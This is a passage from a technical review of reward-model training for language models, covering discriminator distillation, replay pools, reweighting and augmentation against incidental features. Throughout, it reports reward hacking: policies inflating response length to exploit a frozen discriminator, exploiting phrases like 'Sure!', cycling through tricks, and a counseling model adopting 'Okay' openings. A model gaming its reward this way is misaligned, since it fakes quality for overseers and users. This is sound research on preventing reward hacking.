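Because PARED's discriminator is simple, Wiliński and colleagues could also watch a policy exploit a single feature. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 expert responses and then trained it against the discriminator's reward. In one run they froze the discriminator. In the other they refitted it at every step, giving half the weight to the initial data and half to recent policy responses with matching expert responses.

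| | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in the first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length in the last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Final held-out AUC | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen discriminator gave length a large positive weight, and the policy nearly tripled the length of its responses. The expert's responses averaged only 532 tokens, so the policy moved away from the behavior it was supposed to imitate. By the end, its responses outscored the expert's about 92% of the time. Refitting suppressed the problem, although responses still became somewhat longer. In a direct comparison, the policy from the refitted run won 84.2% of the decided cases.

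Overfitting may have contributed to the frozen discriminator's mistake, though the study did not test this. After fine-tuning, the policy resembled the expert so closely that the discriminator in the refitted run began with a held-out AUC of 0.522, barely better than guessing. A discriminator fitted to such similar responses has few differences to learn, and its weight on length may have been largely accidental. When training started from the original model, which was much easier to tell from the expert (AUC 0.831), freezing the discriminator caused no comparable growth in length.

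Removing length from the eight features worked almost as well as refitting. Without length, the fine-tuned policy reached a win rate of 83.7% with a frozen discriminator and 84.6% with a refitted one. The large benefit of refitting shown in the table therefore came from correcting one exploitable feature.

Refitting can correct this kind of error because a policy that overshoots becomes easy to recognize. Once its responses are much longer than the expert's, the discriminator can identify them by length and gives them lower scores. A policy that copies the expert's irrelevant habits without exceeding them does not become easier to recognize, so the refitted discriminator keeps rewarding those habits until the policy matches the expert.

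### Have the students improved?

The students in the GAD experiments gave better answers, whereas we would expect them only to sound more like the teacher if their discriminators had learned only who wrote the text. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o write a reference answer to each test prompt, then grade that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. They report the student's share of the combined grade as a percentage, so 50 means the two answers got the same grade. If the reference answer earns an 8, a score of 45.8 corresponds to a student grade of about 6.8, and 48.9 to about 7.7.

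The following results are for held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, the collection of real user conversations that also supplied the training prompts. The teacher scored 51.7, and its responses averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Score before | SeqKD | GAD | Tokens before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
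| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

GAD also beat SeqKD on three other sets of prompts that neither method had trained on. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge. They compared three of the GAD students with their original versions and with SeqKD students, and in almost all comparisons GAD won more than 50% of the time and lost less than 30%.

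The SeqKD student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower. This is evidence against the simplest authorship explanation, that the discriminator mainly rewards the phrases the teacher uses most.

The token counts are harder to interpret. Every GAD student wrote longer responses than the teacher, by up to a third, although the discriminator trained on fresh samples throughout. Under the ideal score, responses that long should have earned less reward because their length would identify them as the student's. Ye and colleagues also reported the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable response length. Since the judge was instructed to reward detail, longer answers may account for some of the improvement.

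Longer answers probably don't account for all of the gain in scores. Answers from Cui and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter student averaged 328 tokens with GRGC and 438 with GAD, but a different judge scored GRGC higher, 50.2 to 48.4. A good discriminator-based reward can therefore raise scores without making answers longer.

A larger discriminator did not help either. Replacing the 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the smallest student's score from 48.9 to 47.8. Ye and colleagues attribute the decline to an imbalance between the two networks. Larger models are generally better judges of quality, but they are probably also better at recognizing authors, which would produce such an imbalance.

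Ma and colleagues repeated the GAD comparison with three other judges and averaged the scores over four sets of prompts. All three judges scored GAD's students higher than the original models, by 0.6 to 2.7 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 2.1 to 4.1 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. GAD's advantage over SeqKD was smaller. For Qwen it was 0.5, 0.1 and 1.9 points, so much of Qwen's improvement may come from imitating the teacher, which SeqKD also does, rather than from the discriminator's reward.

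Cui and colleagues tested small Qwen2.5 students on four benchmarks that a program can grade, so the judge's preferences don't affect the scores. IFEval checks whether responses obey precise instructions, such as a word limit, and the other three test math. The figures are percentages correct.

| Test | Student | Training data | Before | SeqKD | GAD | GRGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (strict) | 1.5B | Chat | not reported | 54.6 | 54.3 | 56.1 |
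| IFEval (strict) | 3B | Chat | not reported | 66.9 | 68.4 | 71.0 |
| Math500 | 1.5B | Chat | 46.4 | 39.8 | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| Minerva Math | 1.5B | Mathematics | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 17.7 |
| Gaokao-MathQA | 1.5B | Mathematics | 43.5 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 49.1 |

After training on chat, the GAD student solved 12 fewer of the 500 Math500 problems than the model it started from, even though judges preferred its conversation. The drop could be chance. Only 3.4% of the chat prompts were mathematical, so the discriminator had few opportunities to learn that the teacher's calculations were better. GAD training on worked math solutions improved both math scores.

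This is roughly what the ideal score predicts. The reward improves an ability if the teacher is visibly better at it on the training prompts, but does little to preserve abilities that those prompts rarely exercise. GRGC's gains on all four tests suggest that its wider score differences often reflected quality.

In PARED, learning from an expert beat rewarding quality directly for Qwen but not for Gemma. The direct-reward baseline skipped the discriminator and used the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward. Starting from fine-tuned Qwen, PARED won 85.8% of decided comparisons with the original model, while the direct reward won 73.8%, less than the 79.0% for fine-tuning alone. Starting from fine-tuned Gemma, PARED won 61.8% and the direct reward won 75.9%. For Gemma, the differences between expert and policy were a poorer guide to the judge's preferences than the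 two explicit quality ratings.

### Tests that separate source from quality

Student performance is indirect evidence about a reward model, because warmup, answer length and the judge's preferences also affect it. A more direct test would sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy, collect independent judgments of their quality, and measure how often the reward model's ranking of two responses agrees with those judgments. The judgments could come from people, a gold reward model or a program that checks answers.

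Recognizing the author doesn't help a reward model rank two responses from the same policy. Sun and colleagues found that even a classifier trained to identify which sampling method had produced a given response from one model was only 50% to 60% accurate. Testing on pairs of the policy's own responses also matches how GRPO uses the scores. A reward model that picks the teacher's response 95% of the time but ranks the policy's own responses correctly only 52% of the time is mostly recognizing authors. The test needs a fair number of pairs. With 400, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be only weak evidence of any ability to rank them.

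A variation on the best-of-16 experiment could settle whether low diversity explains the discriminator's result. The gold judge would also choose the best of the same 16 candidates, and its choices would be compared with the same random opponents. A win rate of only about 60% would mean that the candidates differed little in quality and the discriminator did about as well as possible, whereas 90% would mean that it missed real differences.

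When answers are checkable, researchers can also measure how much authorship and correctness each contribute to the score. These average scores are invented:

| Author | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Policy | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Here, being correct raises an answer's score by 0.8, while being written by the teacher raises it by 3.1. The teacher's wrong answers therefore score higher than the policy's correct ones, which shouldn't happen if the score measures correctness. An ordinary held-out test would miss this.

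For writing without a checkable answer, the usual suggestion is to compare responses of similar length and style, but it is hard to match them closely enough to hide the author. Sun and colleagues instructed four models to write a single paragraph of no more than 100 words, and a classifier still identified the author 93.0% of the time, down from 96.3%. Asking for plain text without formatting reduced accuracy only to 91.4%. Anyone who builds matched pairs should therefore train a new classifier to guess the author of each response. If the classifier is right much more often than chance, the reward model's preference for the teacher's responses in those pairs could still be a preference for the teacher's writing habits.

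Editing a single response avoids much of this difficulty, because everything outside the edit stays the same. Changing a correct "1,440 minutes" to "1,240 minutes" makes an answer worse without changing its style, while adding "Sure!" changes the style but not the quality. A reward model that measures quality should give the answer a much lower score after the first edit and nearly the same score after the second.

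*From Approximation to Emergence* argues that the source of the rejected responses in the training data determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. It also warns that labels become noisy and expensive when the two responses are very similar. Deliberate edits avoid this problem because the better version is known in advance, but they can test only for the flaws and habits that someone thought to include.

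## Does keeping older samples help?

Adding older samples to a small pool should reduce overfitting by making the pool larger. Older samples can also stop a reward model from forgetting the faults of earlier policies. But they don't show how the policy behaves now, and they may take the place of samples that do.

Three separate problems can let the policy's reward rise while its responses get worse. A reward model trained on too few samples memorizes them and ranks new pairs badly, even pairs from the same policy. One trained only on the latest samples may forget faults it used to penalize, and the policy can return to them. A stale reward model has never trained on responses like the current policy's.

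Testing the reward model on new pairs from different versions of the policy can distinguish these problems. The accuracies in this example are invented:

| Problem | Training pairs | New pairs, earlier policy | New pairs, current policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few samples | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| Forgetting | 85% | 60% | 80% |
| Staleness | 85% | 80% | 60% |

Keeping older samples may help when the reward model has too little data or forgets what it learned earlier. Fixing staleness requires fresh samples, or at least a way to make old samples resemble fresh ones.

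### The cost of a stale discriminator

The clearest example of staleness is Ye and colleagues' frozen discriminator. After about 300 steps, their student learned to exploit it with very long responses. This did not happen when they kept updating the discriminator.

A shortage of samples is an unlikely explanation for the student's exploitation of the frozen discriminator. The student trained for one pass on the teacher's responses, then stayed fixed while the discriminator trained for two passes on the student's responses to about 200,000 prompts. When the student resumed training at 256 prompts per step, it was exploiting the discriminator before getting through 40% of the prompts once. The frozen version of the student had presumably written few very long responses, so the discriminator had little training signal to score them low.

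The comparison provides little evidence about overfitting, however. It didn't vary the number of fresh samples or measure how well either discriminator ranked held-out pairs. It also didn't test older samples, because the updated discriminator trained only on the student's latest responses.

### More data or fresher data?

Wolf and colleagues did compare different mixtures of old and new samples. By the last of their four rounds, the pools looked like this:

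| Pool | Total pairs | Pairs from the latest policy | Gold score of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest only | 1,000 | 1,000 | Well above a single round |
| Equal-sized mixture | 1,000 | about 250 | Slightly above latest only |
| All data | 4,000 | 1,000 | Clearly the best |

Retraining on even the latest-only pool was much better than not retraining. After a single round, with no retraining, the policy's gold score became negative once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. Retraining on any of the three pools kept the score positive. Using all the data helped most at divergences between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in the second round.

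The equal-sized mixture replaced three quarters of the fresh pairs with older ones, yet it did no worse than the latest-only pool. The pool with four times as many pairs did clearly better. These results suggest that the number of pairs mattered more than their age. The mixture's small advantage over the latest-only pool could easily be chance, especially since Wolf and colleagues had only four runs of the latest-only version and eight of the others.

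However, the larger pool also gave the reward model more training. With five passes and 32 pairs per update, 4,000 pairs provide 625 updates, compared with 156 for 1,000 pairs. A fairer test would add a pool of 4,000 pairs from the latest policy and give every reward model the same number of updates. If the reward model trained on that pool performed about as well as the one trained on all the data, older pairs would be useful mainly because they save collecting new ones.

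Some older pairs also stayed relevant in this comparison because the policy restarted from the same supervised model in every round. The pairs from round one came from that model, so they still resembled each new policy's responses at the start of its training. The latest-only pool left them out after the first round.

GAD and many other methods continue training the same policy instead. When Wolf and colleagues tried this with the equal-sized mixture, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. They attribute this to prolonged training making the policy's outputs less varied, which older samples in the reward model's pool cannot reverse.

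Another option is to keep the old reward models instead of their samples. With 70 million parameters per model, averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far was little better than using the latest one. With 160 million, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the all-data result by the fourth round, but both methods require running every reward model on every response.

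### Persistent negatives

Ma and colleagues tested older samples in GAD, where the policy trains continuously. Their pool holds 4,096 complete comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's response and a student response. One step works as follows:

1. The student writes new responses, which are paired with the teacher's.
2. The discriminator trains on 256 comparisons, half of them new and half drawn at random from the pool.
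3. The updated discriminator scores the new responses, and the student trains on these scores.
4. The new comparisons enter the pool, and the oldest ones leave.

Ma and colleagues call the older student responses persistent negatives. These responses affect the student only through the discriminator. The pool covers the latest 16 of the run's 748 steps, so even its oldest responses come from a student much like the current one.

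The pool does not give the discriminator more data. In ordinary GAD, the discriminator trains once on each of the 256 new comparisons. With the pool, it has a 1/2 chance of using a comparison immediately and a 1/32 chance at each of the next 16 steps. The probability that it never uses the comparison is

1/2 × (31/32)^16 = 0.30

The discriminator therefore trains on about 30% fewer different comparisons, and any benefit must come from something other than a larger sample.

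Keeping older samples helped. The table below shows each method's improvement over the original student, in percentage points of the combined grade, averaged over four sets of prompts. Both methods started from the same warmup and used the same amount of discriminator training.

| Student | Judge | GAD | GAD with older samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 72B | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 27B | 1.1 | 2.4 |
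| Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 72B | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 27B | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 | 5.3 |

Keeping older samples added 1.0 to 2.0 points. If the reference answer earns 8 out of 10, one point is worth about a third of a grade. The gain is small in absolute terms but large compared with what GAD achieved, especially for Qwen.

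All 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set favored the version with older samples. Ma and colleagues caution that these results are not independent, because the combinations share prompts, reference answers and grading instructions. They also trained each student with only three random seeds.

### Why would slightly older samples help?

Older samples change the ideal score under the reference rule, because a mixture replaces the policy's probability in the ratio of teacher to policy probability. If half the comparisons come from the pool, the score becomes

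r(x, y) = log[teacher probability / (0.5 × current probability + 0.5 × pool probability)] + c(x)

In Ma and colleagues' example of a teacher that writes type A 80% of the time and a student that writes it 20% of the time, fresh samples put A's score 2.77 above B's. Now suppose that the pool contains equal numbers of A and B. The mixture is then 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to

log(0.8/0.35) - log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01

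A is still ahead, but the score reacts less strongly to a temporary change in the student.

In this example, however, the smaller gap would not affect the student, because GRPO's normalization cancels out the size of the gap when there are only two possible scores. Older samples affect training only if they change the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three types of response.

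Ma and colleagues also describe a student that shifts abruptly from invented facts to unhelpful refusals. With some made-up percentages, this case shows how a discriminator can forget:

| Response | Teacher | Current student | Pool | Score from fresh samples | Score from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 80% | 40% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Invented facts | 10% | 5% | 50% | 0.69 | -1.01 |
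| Refusal | 10% | 55% | 10% | -1.70 | -1.18 |

The current student rarely invents facts, so a discriminator trained only on its responses gives invented facts the same score as correct answers. That would encourage the student to start inventing facts again. A discriminator also trained on older samples scores both invented facts and the student's current fault well below correct answers.

The total loss is half the average loss on new comparisons plus half the average loss on old ones. If the discriminator began to rank the old comparisons wrongly by a margin of 5, they would add about 2.5 to the total, so it cannot reach a low loss while forgetting them.

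The cost is that the mixture no longer describes the current student. Ma and colleagues express the trade-off as a comparison of two errors. Let V_fresh and V_pool be the variances of the learned scores, which measure how much the scores depend on the particular samples and other chance events in training. Let B be the bias that older samples introduce. If training on fresh samples has no bias, older samples reduce the expected squared error when

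B² < V_fresh - V_pool

For example, suppose older samples reduce the variance from 1.0 to 0.6. If B² is 0.25, the total error falls from 1.0 to 0.85. If the student is changing quickly and B² is 0.5, the total error rises to 1.1. Ma and colleagues assume that the variance falls rather than proving it. They also measure bias against the ideal score for the current student, not against quality. In the example with invented facts, the mixture is biased by this definition but ranks the three responses more sensibly.

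The discriminator's accuracy on new responses is consistent with this account. Ma and colleagues measured it before each update in one of their runs:

| | GAD | GAD with older samples |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 89.4% | 90.3% |
| Standard deviation over time | 8.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Lowest accuracy | 41.4% | 46.1% |
| Steps below 50% | 6 | 1 |

When accuracy falls below 50%, the discriminator scores the student's response higher than the teacher's in most pairs. Keeping older samples made this rarer, but it happened in less than 1% of steps even without them. Each discriminator was also paired with a different student, so the steadier accuracy could be partly due to a steadier student.

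Ma and colleagues had the final versions of both discriminators score the same eight responses to each of 128 held-out prompts. The average rank correlation within each group of eight was 0.80. The older samples did change some rankings, but the test had no independent judgments to show which discriminator judged quality more accurately.

### Forgetting and cycling

A pool that covers 16 steps cannot keep examples of a fault from hundreds of steps ago. For this reason, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) kept samples for much longer in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, trains one language model both as a policy that answers questions and as a critic. The critic compares the policy's answer with an expert's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The policy earns a reward when the critic labels its answer as the expert's, and a smaller reward for a tie.

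Without a record of past answers, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks. Cai and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, which is also a known problem in GANs. To address it, they store all the policy's past answers in a replay buffer. Half the critic's comparisons come from this buffer and half from the current batch.

Removing the buffer lowered the accuracy of a policy with 1.5 billion parameters from 41.3% to 35.4% on DeepMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers reached 35.7%, so the adversarial training had no advantage without the buffer. Removing any of four other components reduced accuracy less, to between 35.9% and 39.4%.

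The 5.9-point drop is slightly more than twice its standard error, which accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. A program checked the answers, so the result does not depend on a judge's preferences. It is therefore stronger evidence than most that older samples can help a reward model improve a policy's actual ability.

Even with the buffer, the rewards of the policy and critic oscillated when a larger RARO model learned to write poetry, though the poems improved overall. Cai and colleagues compare the oscillation to GAN discriminators overfitting temporary artifacts in the generator's images. They also suggest that some of it could reflect real ambiguity, because a poem can be good in several styles.

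VARL, from *Right in the Right Way* (2026), combines human demonstrations with an automatic check of the policy's answers. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a buffer of the latest samples and half from a reservoir, a random selection from the entire run. Once a reservoir with k places is full, a standard way to maintain it is to admit the nth sample with probability k/n and remove a random older one. After 10,000 samples, each has a 10% chance of being in a reservoir with 1,000 places.

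With only a reservoir, the discriminator would train mostly on old samples and become out of date. After 1,000 steps that each contribute the same number of samples, only about 1% of the reservoir would come from the latest ten steps. The buffer of recent samples solves this problem, while the reservoir keeps some evidence of early faults however long training lasts.

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses separate buffers for positive and negative examples. A policy's reasoning counts as positive if it reaches the same answer as the expert's. As the policy improves, positive examples become more common, so a single buffer would contain mostly wrong answers early on and mostly right ones later. Sampling equally from the two buffers keeps the proportions constant.

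This method updates the reward model three times for every policy update, using buffers that hold the 50 most recent batches. If each update uses as many examples as one new batch, the reward model trains on each example about three times. The buffers spread these repetitions over 50 steps instead of running them one after another, and mix them with other examples, which should make memorization less likely.

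| Method | What the reward model trains on | Age of the oldest samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Half new, half from the pool | 16 steps |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Balanced positive and negative examples from recent batches | 50 batches |
| Cai and colleagues | Half new, half from all past answers | Whole run |
| *Right in the Right Way* | Half recent, half from a reservoir | Whole run |

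The idea of keeping older samples predates language models. Ma and colleagues cite a 2017 history buffer for adversarial image generation and a 2019 replay method for imitation learning.

### Can weights make old comparisons current?

If old comparisons no longer represent the policy, a developer can give more weight to those that still do. Ackermann and colleagues use the importance weight

w = [p_now(better) × p_now(worse)] / [p_old(better) × p_old(worse)]

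where p_now and p_old are the probabilities that the current and original policies would write each response. A pair that the current policy is twice as likely to produce gets a weight of 2. The weighted average of the losses then estimates the loss on the current policy's own pairs.

This works because a person's choice between two given responses does not depend on which policy wrote them. Under the reference rule, the choice does depend on the policy, so the formula does not apply in this form.

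Weighting reduces the amount of usable data. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Five old pairs might have weights of 4, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The weights add up to 5 and their squares to 16.3, so the effective sample size, n_eff, is 25/16.3, or about 1.5. Because one pair has 80% of the weight, the five together count for about as much as 1.5 equally weighted pairs.

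The problem is worse for long responses because the probability ratios of all the tokens multiply. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with variance s², the effective share of the data is roughly e^(-s²). Suppose each pair contains 600 tokens and each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then s² is 600 × 0.01 = 6, and the effective share is about 0.25%, so 10,000 old pairs would be equivalent to about 25. By the earlier estimate for 10,000 accidental features, a useless feature could then appear up to 93% accurate.

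Ackermann and colleagues prove a related result. With N pairs and a largest weight of W, part of their bound on the reward model's excess loss is proportional to

W / √N

If the largest weight doubles, it therefore takes four times as many pairs to keep this part of the bound the same. The error disappears with unlimited data, but it would not if the old pairs were unweighted.

Developers can flatten the weights by raising them to a power between 0 and 1. In the example with five pairs, taking square roots increases n_eff from 1.5 to 3.1 but introduces some bias toward the old policy. Ackermann and colleagues flattened their weights far more, using a power of 0.001 in the language experiments. At that power, even a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more than one whose probability has not changed.

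Weights this close to equal can have changed the reward model only modestly. In a single-run test, one round of reweighting reached a win rate of 68.6%, compared with 67.5% from changing only the drift penalty. Stronger weighting showed no clear trend, with win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% at powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03.

The clearest support for reweighting itself comes from the toy task with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues did not flatten the weights. Reweighting made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, so the policy could keep improving. For long text, labeling fresh responses provides information that reweighting usually cannot recover.

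### When older samples mislead

When comparisons are direct judgments of quality, old ones remain correct after the policy changes. For example, if 1,440 minutes was a better answer than 1,240, it still is. Old pairs do harm mainly when the reward model is too small to fit old and new responses equally well, or when they take the place of new pairs in a limited batch.

Under the reference rule, older samples can also preserve source features. Suppose that the policy used to begin 95% of its answers with "Sure!" but now does so only 5% of the time, like the teacher. A discriminator trained on fresh samples has no reason to penalize the greeting any longer. If half its student responses come from the earlier policy, 50% of them contain the greeting, and the ideal bonus for leaving it out is

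log(0.95/0.5) - log(0.05/0.5) = 2.94

If the teacher is still correct 90% of the time and both versions of the policy 60% of the time, being correct adds only 1.79 to an answer's score, so the discriminator would still rank a wrong answer without the greeting above a correct answer with it. Retraining on fresh samples alone would have removed this error, but including the older samples brings it back.

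They can also push the policy past the behavior it is supposed to imitate. Let t be the share of the teacher's answers that are long, h the share in the pool, and ρ the fraction of student responses that come from the pool. The discriminator stops favoring either length when the policy's share of long answers is

(t - ρh) / (1 - ρ)

If the teacher writes long answers 40% of the time, 60% of the answers in the pool are long, and ρ is 0.5, this target is 20%, half the teacher's rate. If the policy settled at 20% and its answers then filled the pool, the target would rise to 60%.

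A pool whose samples are replaced faster than the policy changes largely avoids this overshoot, because h stays close to the policy's current share. Ma and colleagues' 16-step pool may be short enough. But if the policy returns to a trick after hundreds of steps, a pool that short cannot prevent the slower cycling that Cai and colleagues observed.

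## Do augmentation and consistency regularization work on text?

Rewording an answer can make it clearer, ruder or wrong, whereas shifting a photograph by a few pixels doesn't make it better or worse. Anyone who alters text to train a reward model therefore has to consider whether the altered response still deserves the same score.

| Alteration | Incidental feature it hides | Quality feature it may erase |
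|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Favorite words, memorized strings | Accuracy, tone, clarity |
| Reformatting | Habitual headings, bullets and bold type | A layout that helps the reader or that the prompt requested |
| Length change | Padding, or a habit of writing short answers | Completeness or concision |
| Swapping responses between prompts | Any habit that doesn't depend on the prompt | Merits that don't depend on the prompt, such as sound arithmetic |

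A paraphrase could change a response's meaning, for example by turning "take at most two tablets" into "take two tablets". Swapping prompts leaves the wording of a response alone but places it under a prompt it doesn't answer. If both responses in a pair are off topic, the reward model should score them equally, even if only one contains a calculation error.

### How fragile are reward models?

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their 28 alterations included paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and renamed variables in code. None was meant to change which response was better.

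The ten leading reward models in the test all lost accuracy, sometimes falling below chance. Of the seven that output a score directly, the most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

The mathematics pairs in RewardBench show how an ordinary test can miss this problem. The correct solution always puts its answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. The format is a source feature, like "Sure!", and held-out pairs with the same formats would not have revealed the reliance on it.

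### Training on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains numerical ratings of responses, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrased each response. If a is the score of the original, b the score of its paraphrase and s the human rating, the loss is

loss = (a - s)² + α(a - b)²

They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another reward model with the paraphrases as extra examples, using the loss (a - s)² + (b - s)². This ordinary augmentation already contains a weak consistency penalty. If m is the average of a and b, then

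(a - s)² + (b - s)² = 2(m - s)² + ½(a - b)²

The table shows accuracy in percent on the original pairs, followed by accuracy on the altered ones.

| Type of prompt | Standard training | Augmentation | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 93.0 → 80.8 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 → 54.1 | 67.5 → 54.6 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 79.8 → 72.6 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
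| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 85.2 → 67.0 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy everywhere, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original pairs. On difficult chat prompts, this accounted for more than half of the roughly 8-point reduction. On safety prompts, the penalty lowered accuracy on both sets.

Most of the benefit also came from alterations other than paraphrasing. When reasoning prompts were paraphrased, the standard model dropped 4.9 points and the model with the penalty dropped 5.5. The penalty may therefore work partly by smoothing the reward model in general, rather than by teaching it which changes in wording to ignore.

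Better robustness led to better responses. Wu and colleagues used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses, either as the final output or as data for fine-tuning. The resulting responses from the model with the penalty won up to 59% of comparisons with those from the standard model. This held when they controlled more strictly for length, though the judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases.

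A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores, because preference pairs don't fix the scale of the scores as human ratings do in HelpSteer2. Dividing the penalty by the squared average margin would prevent this.

It is less clear that a separate consistency penalty is necessary. *RetiJev* (2026) trained a small model to grade eye disease from clinical notes, adding one paraphrase per case. Accuracy rose from 83.0% to 99.5% on paraphrased notes, and from 78.1% to 97.4% on notes reworded by a model not used in training. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that rewording an instruction lowered a robot policy's success rate by 32 points. Training on paraphrases removed this loss, and adding a consistency penalty gave no measurable further improvement. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026), a text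 classifier's accuracy was 91.56% without such a penalty and 90.92% with it, a difference within noise.

These three studies trained graders, policies and classifiers on known answers, not reward models on preferences. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is closer because it trained reward models, which compared a robot's behavior with a written instruction. It penalized the variance of their scores across paraphrases of the instruction, which made the scores more stable and more accurate. But the paraphrases changed only the instruction, whereas a text reward model has to ignore rewording of the response it is grading.

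*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses another kind of consistency, which requires no rewriting. It penalizes the difference between a partial response's score and the finished response's score, so the partial score becomes a forecast of the final one. The penalty doesn't discourage a reward model from relying on an opening such as "Sure!", because a score based only on the first word stays the same as the response continues.

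### Swapping responses between prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, introduced an alteration that leaves every response intact. For each training pair, they borrowed the responses from two other, randomly chosen prompts and added two kinds of comparison:

- An on-topic response beats an off-topic one, even if the on-topic response lost its original comparison.
- Two off-topic responses tie.

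This produces 14 new comparisons for every original. Liu and colleagues checked half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those it got substantially wrong, which expanded a dataset of 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million examples.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. When the reward model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of its picks fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The ties contributed little, since policies trained with them had an adjusted win rate of 52.5%, compared with 51.7% for policies trained without them.

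Liu and colleagues also planted a source feature. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then to a random share of the candidates the reward model had to choose from. The ordinary reward model favored candidates with the phrase much more than the one trained on swapped responses did.

Reasoning accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A wrong calculation is wrong under any prompt, so the off-topic ties may have taught the reward model to overlook such errors. But when another group applied the same method to different data, reasoning accuracy rose for five of six reward models.

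That group, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined swapping with deliberate edits in a method called CROME. A language model lists what makes a response to the prompt good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites a response to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Pairs of responses placed under an unrelated prompt serve as ties, with the loss

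tie loss = -½[log sigmoid(Δ) + log sigmoid(-Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models built on Gemma-2-9B.

| Type of prompt | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.26 | 97.21 | 96.28 |
| Difficult chat | 58.85 | 69.15 | 65.83 |
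| Safety | 69.30 | 73.13 | 84.05 |
| Reasoning | 91.17 | 94.35 | 95.70 |
| Average | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |

CROME improved on reasoning despite its ties, possibly because the edits helped the reward model detect errors. CROME also beat RRM on 21 of 23 reWordBench alterations in a related type of reward model that takes both responses as input together.

Srivastava and colleagues compared several sources of ties, and all of them did better than edits alone. Ties under an unrelated prompt had the best average on RewardBench, ahead of ties between a response and its paraphrase. They argue that a paraphrase may accidentally change quality, and that its changes don't resemble the varied differences between real responses.

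Labeling two responses as a tie under an unrelated prompt is also an easy way to create a text equivalent of the constraining sets in the robot experiments, because an off-topic pair shows each author's habits but doesn't show who answered the prompt better.

### Does this evidence apply to retraining?

In all three studies, the researchers finished training the reward model before using it to select responses or train a policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing retraining.

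In one study, researchers trained a language model to act as a clinical counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The policy learned several habits that raised its reward without improving its replies. For instance, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%.

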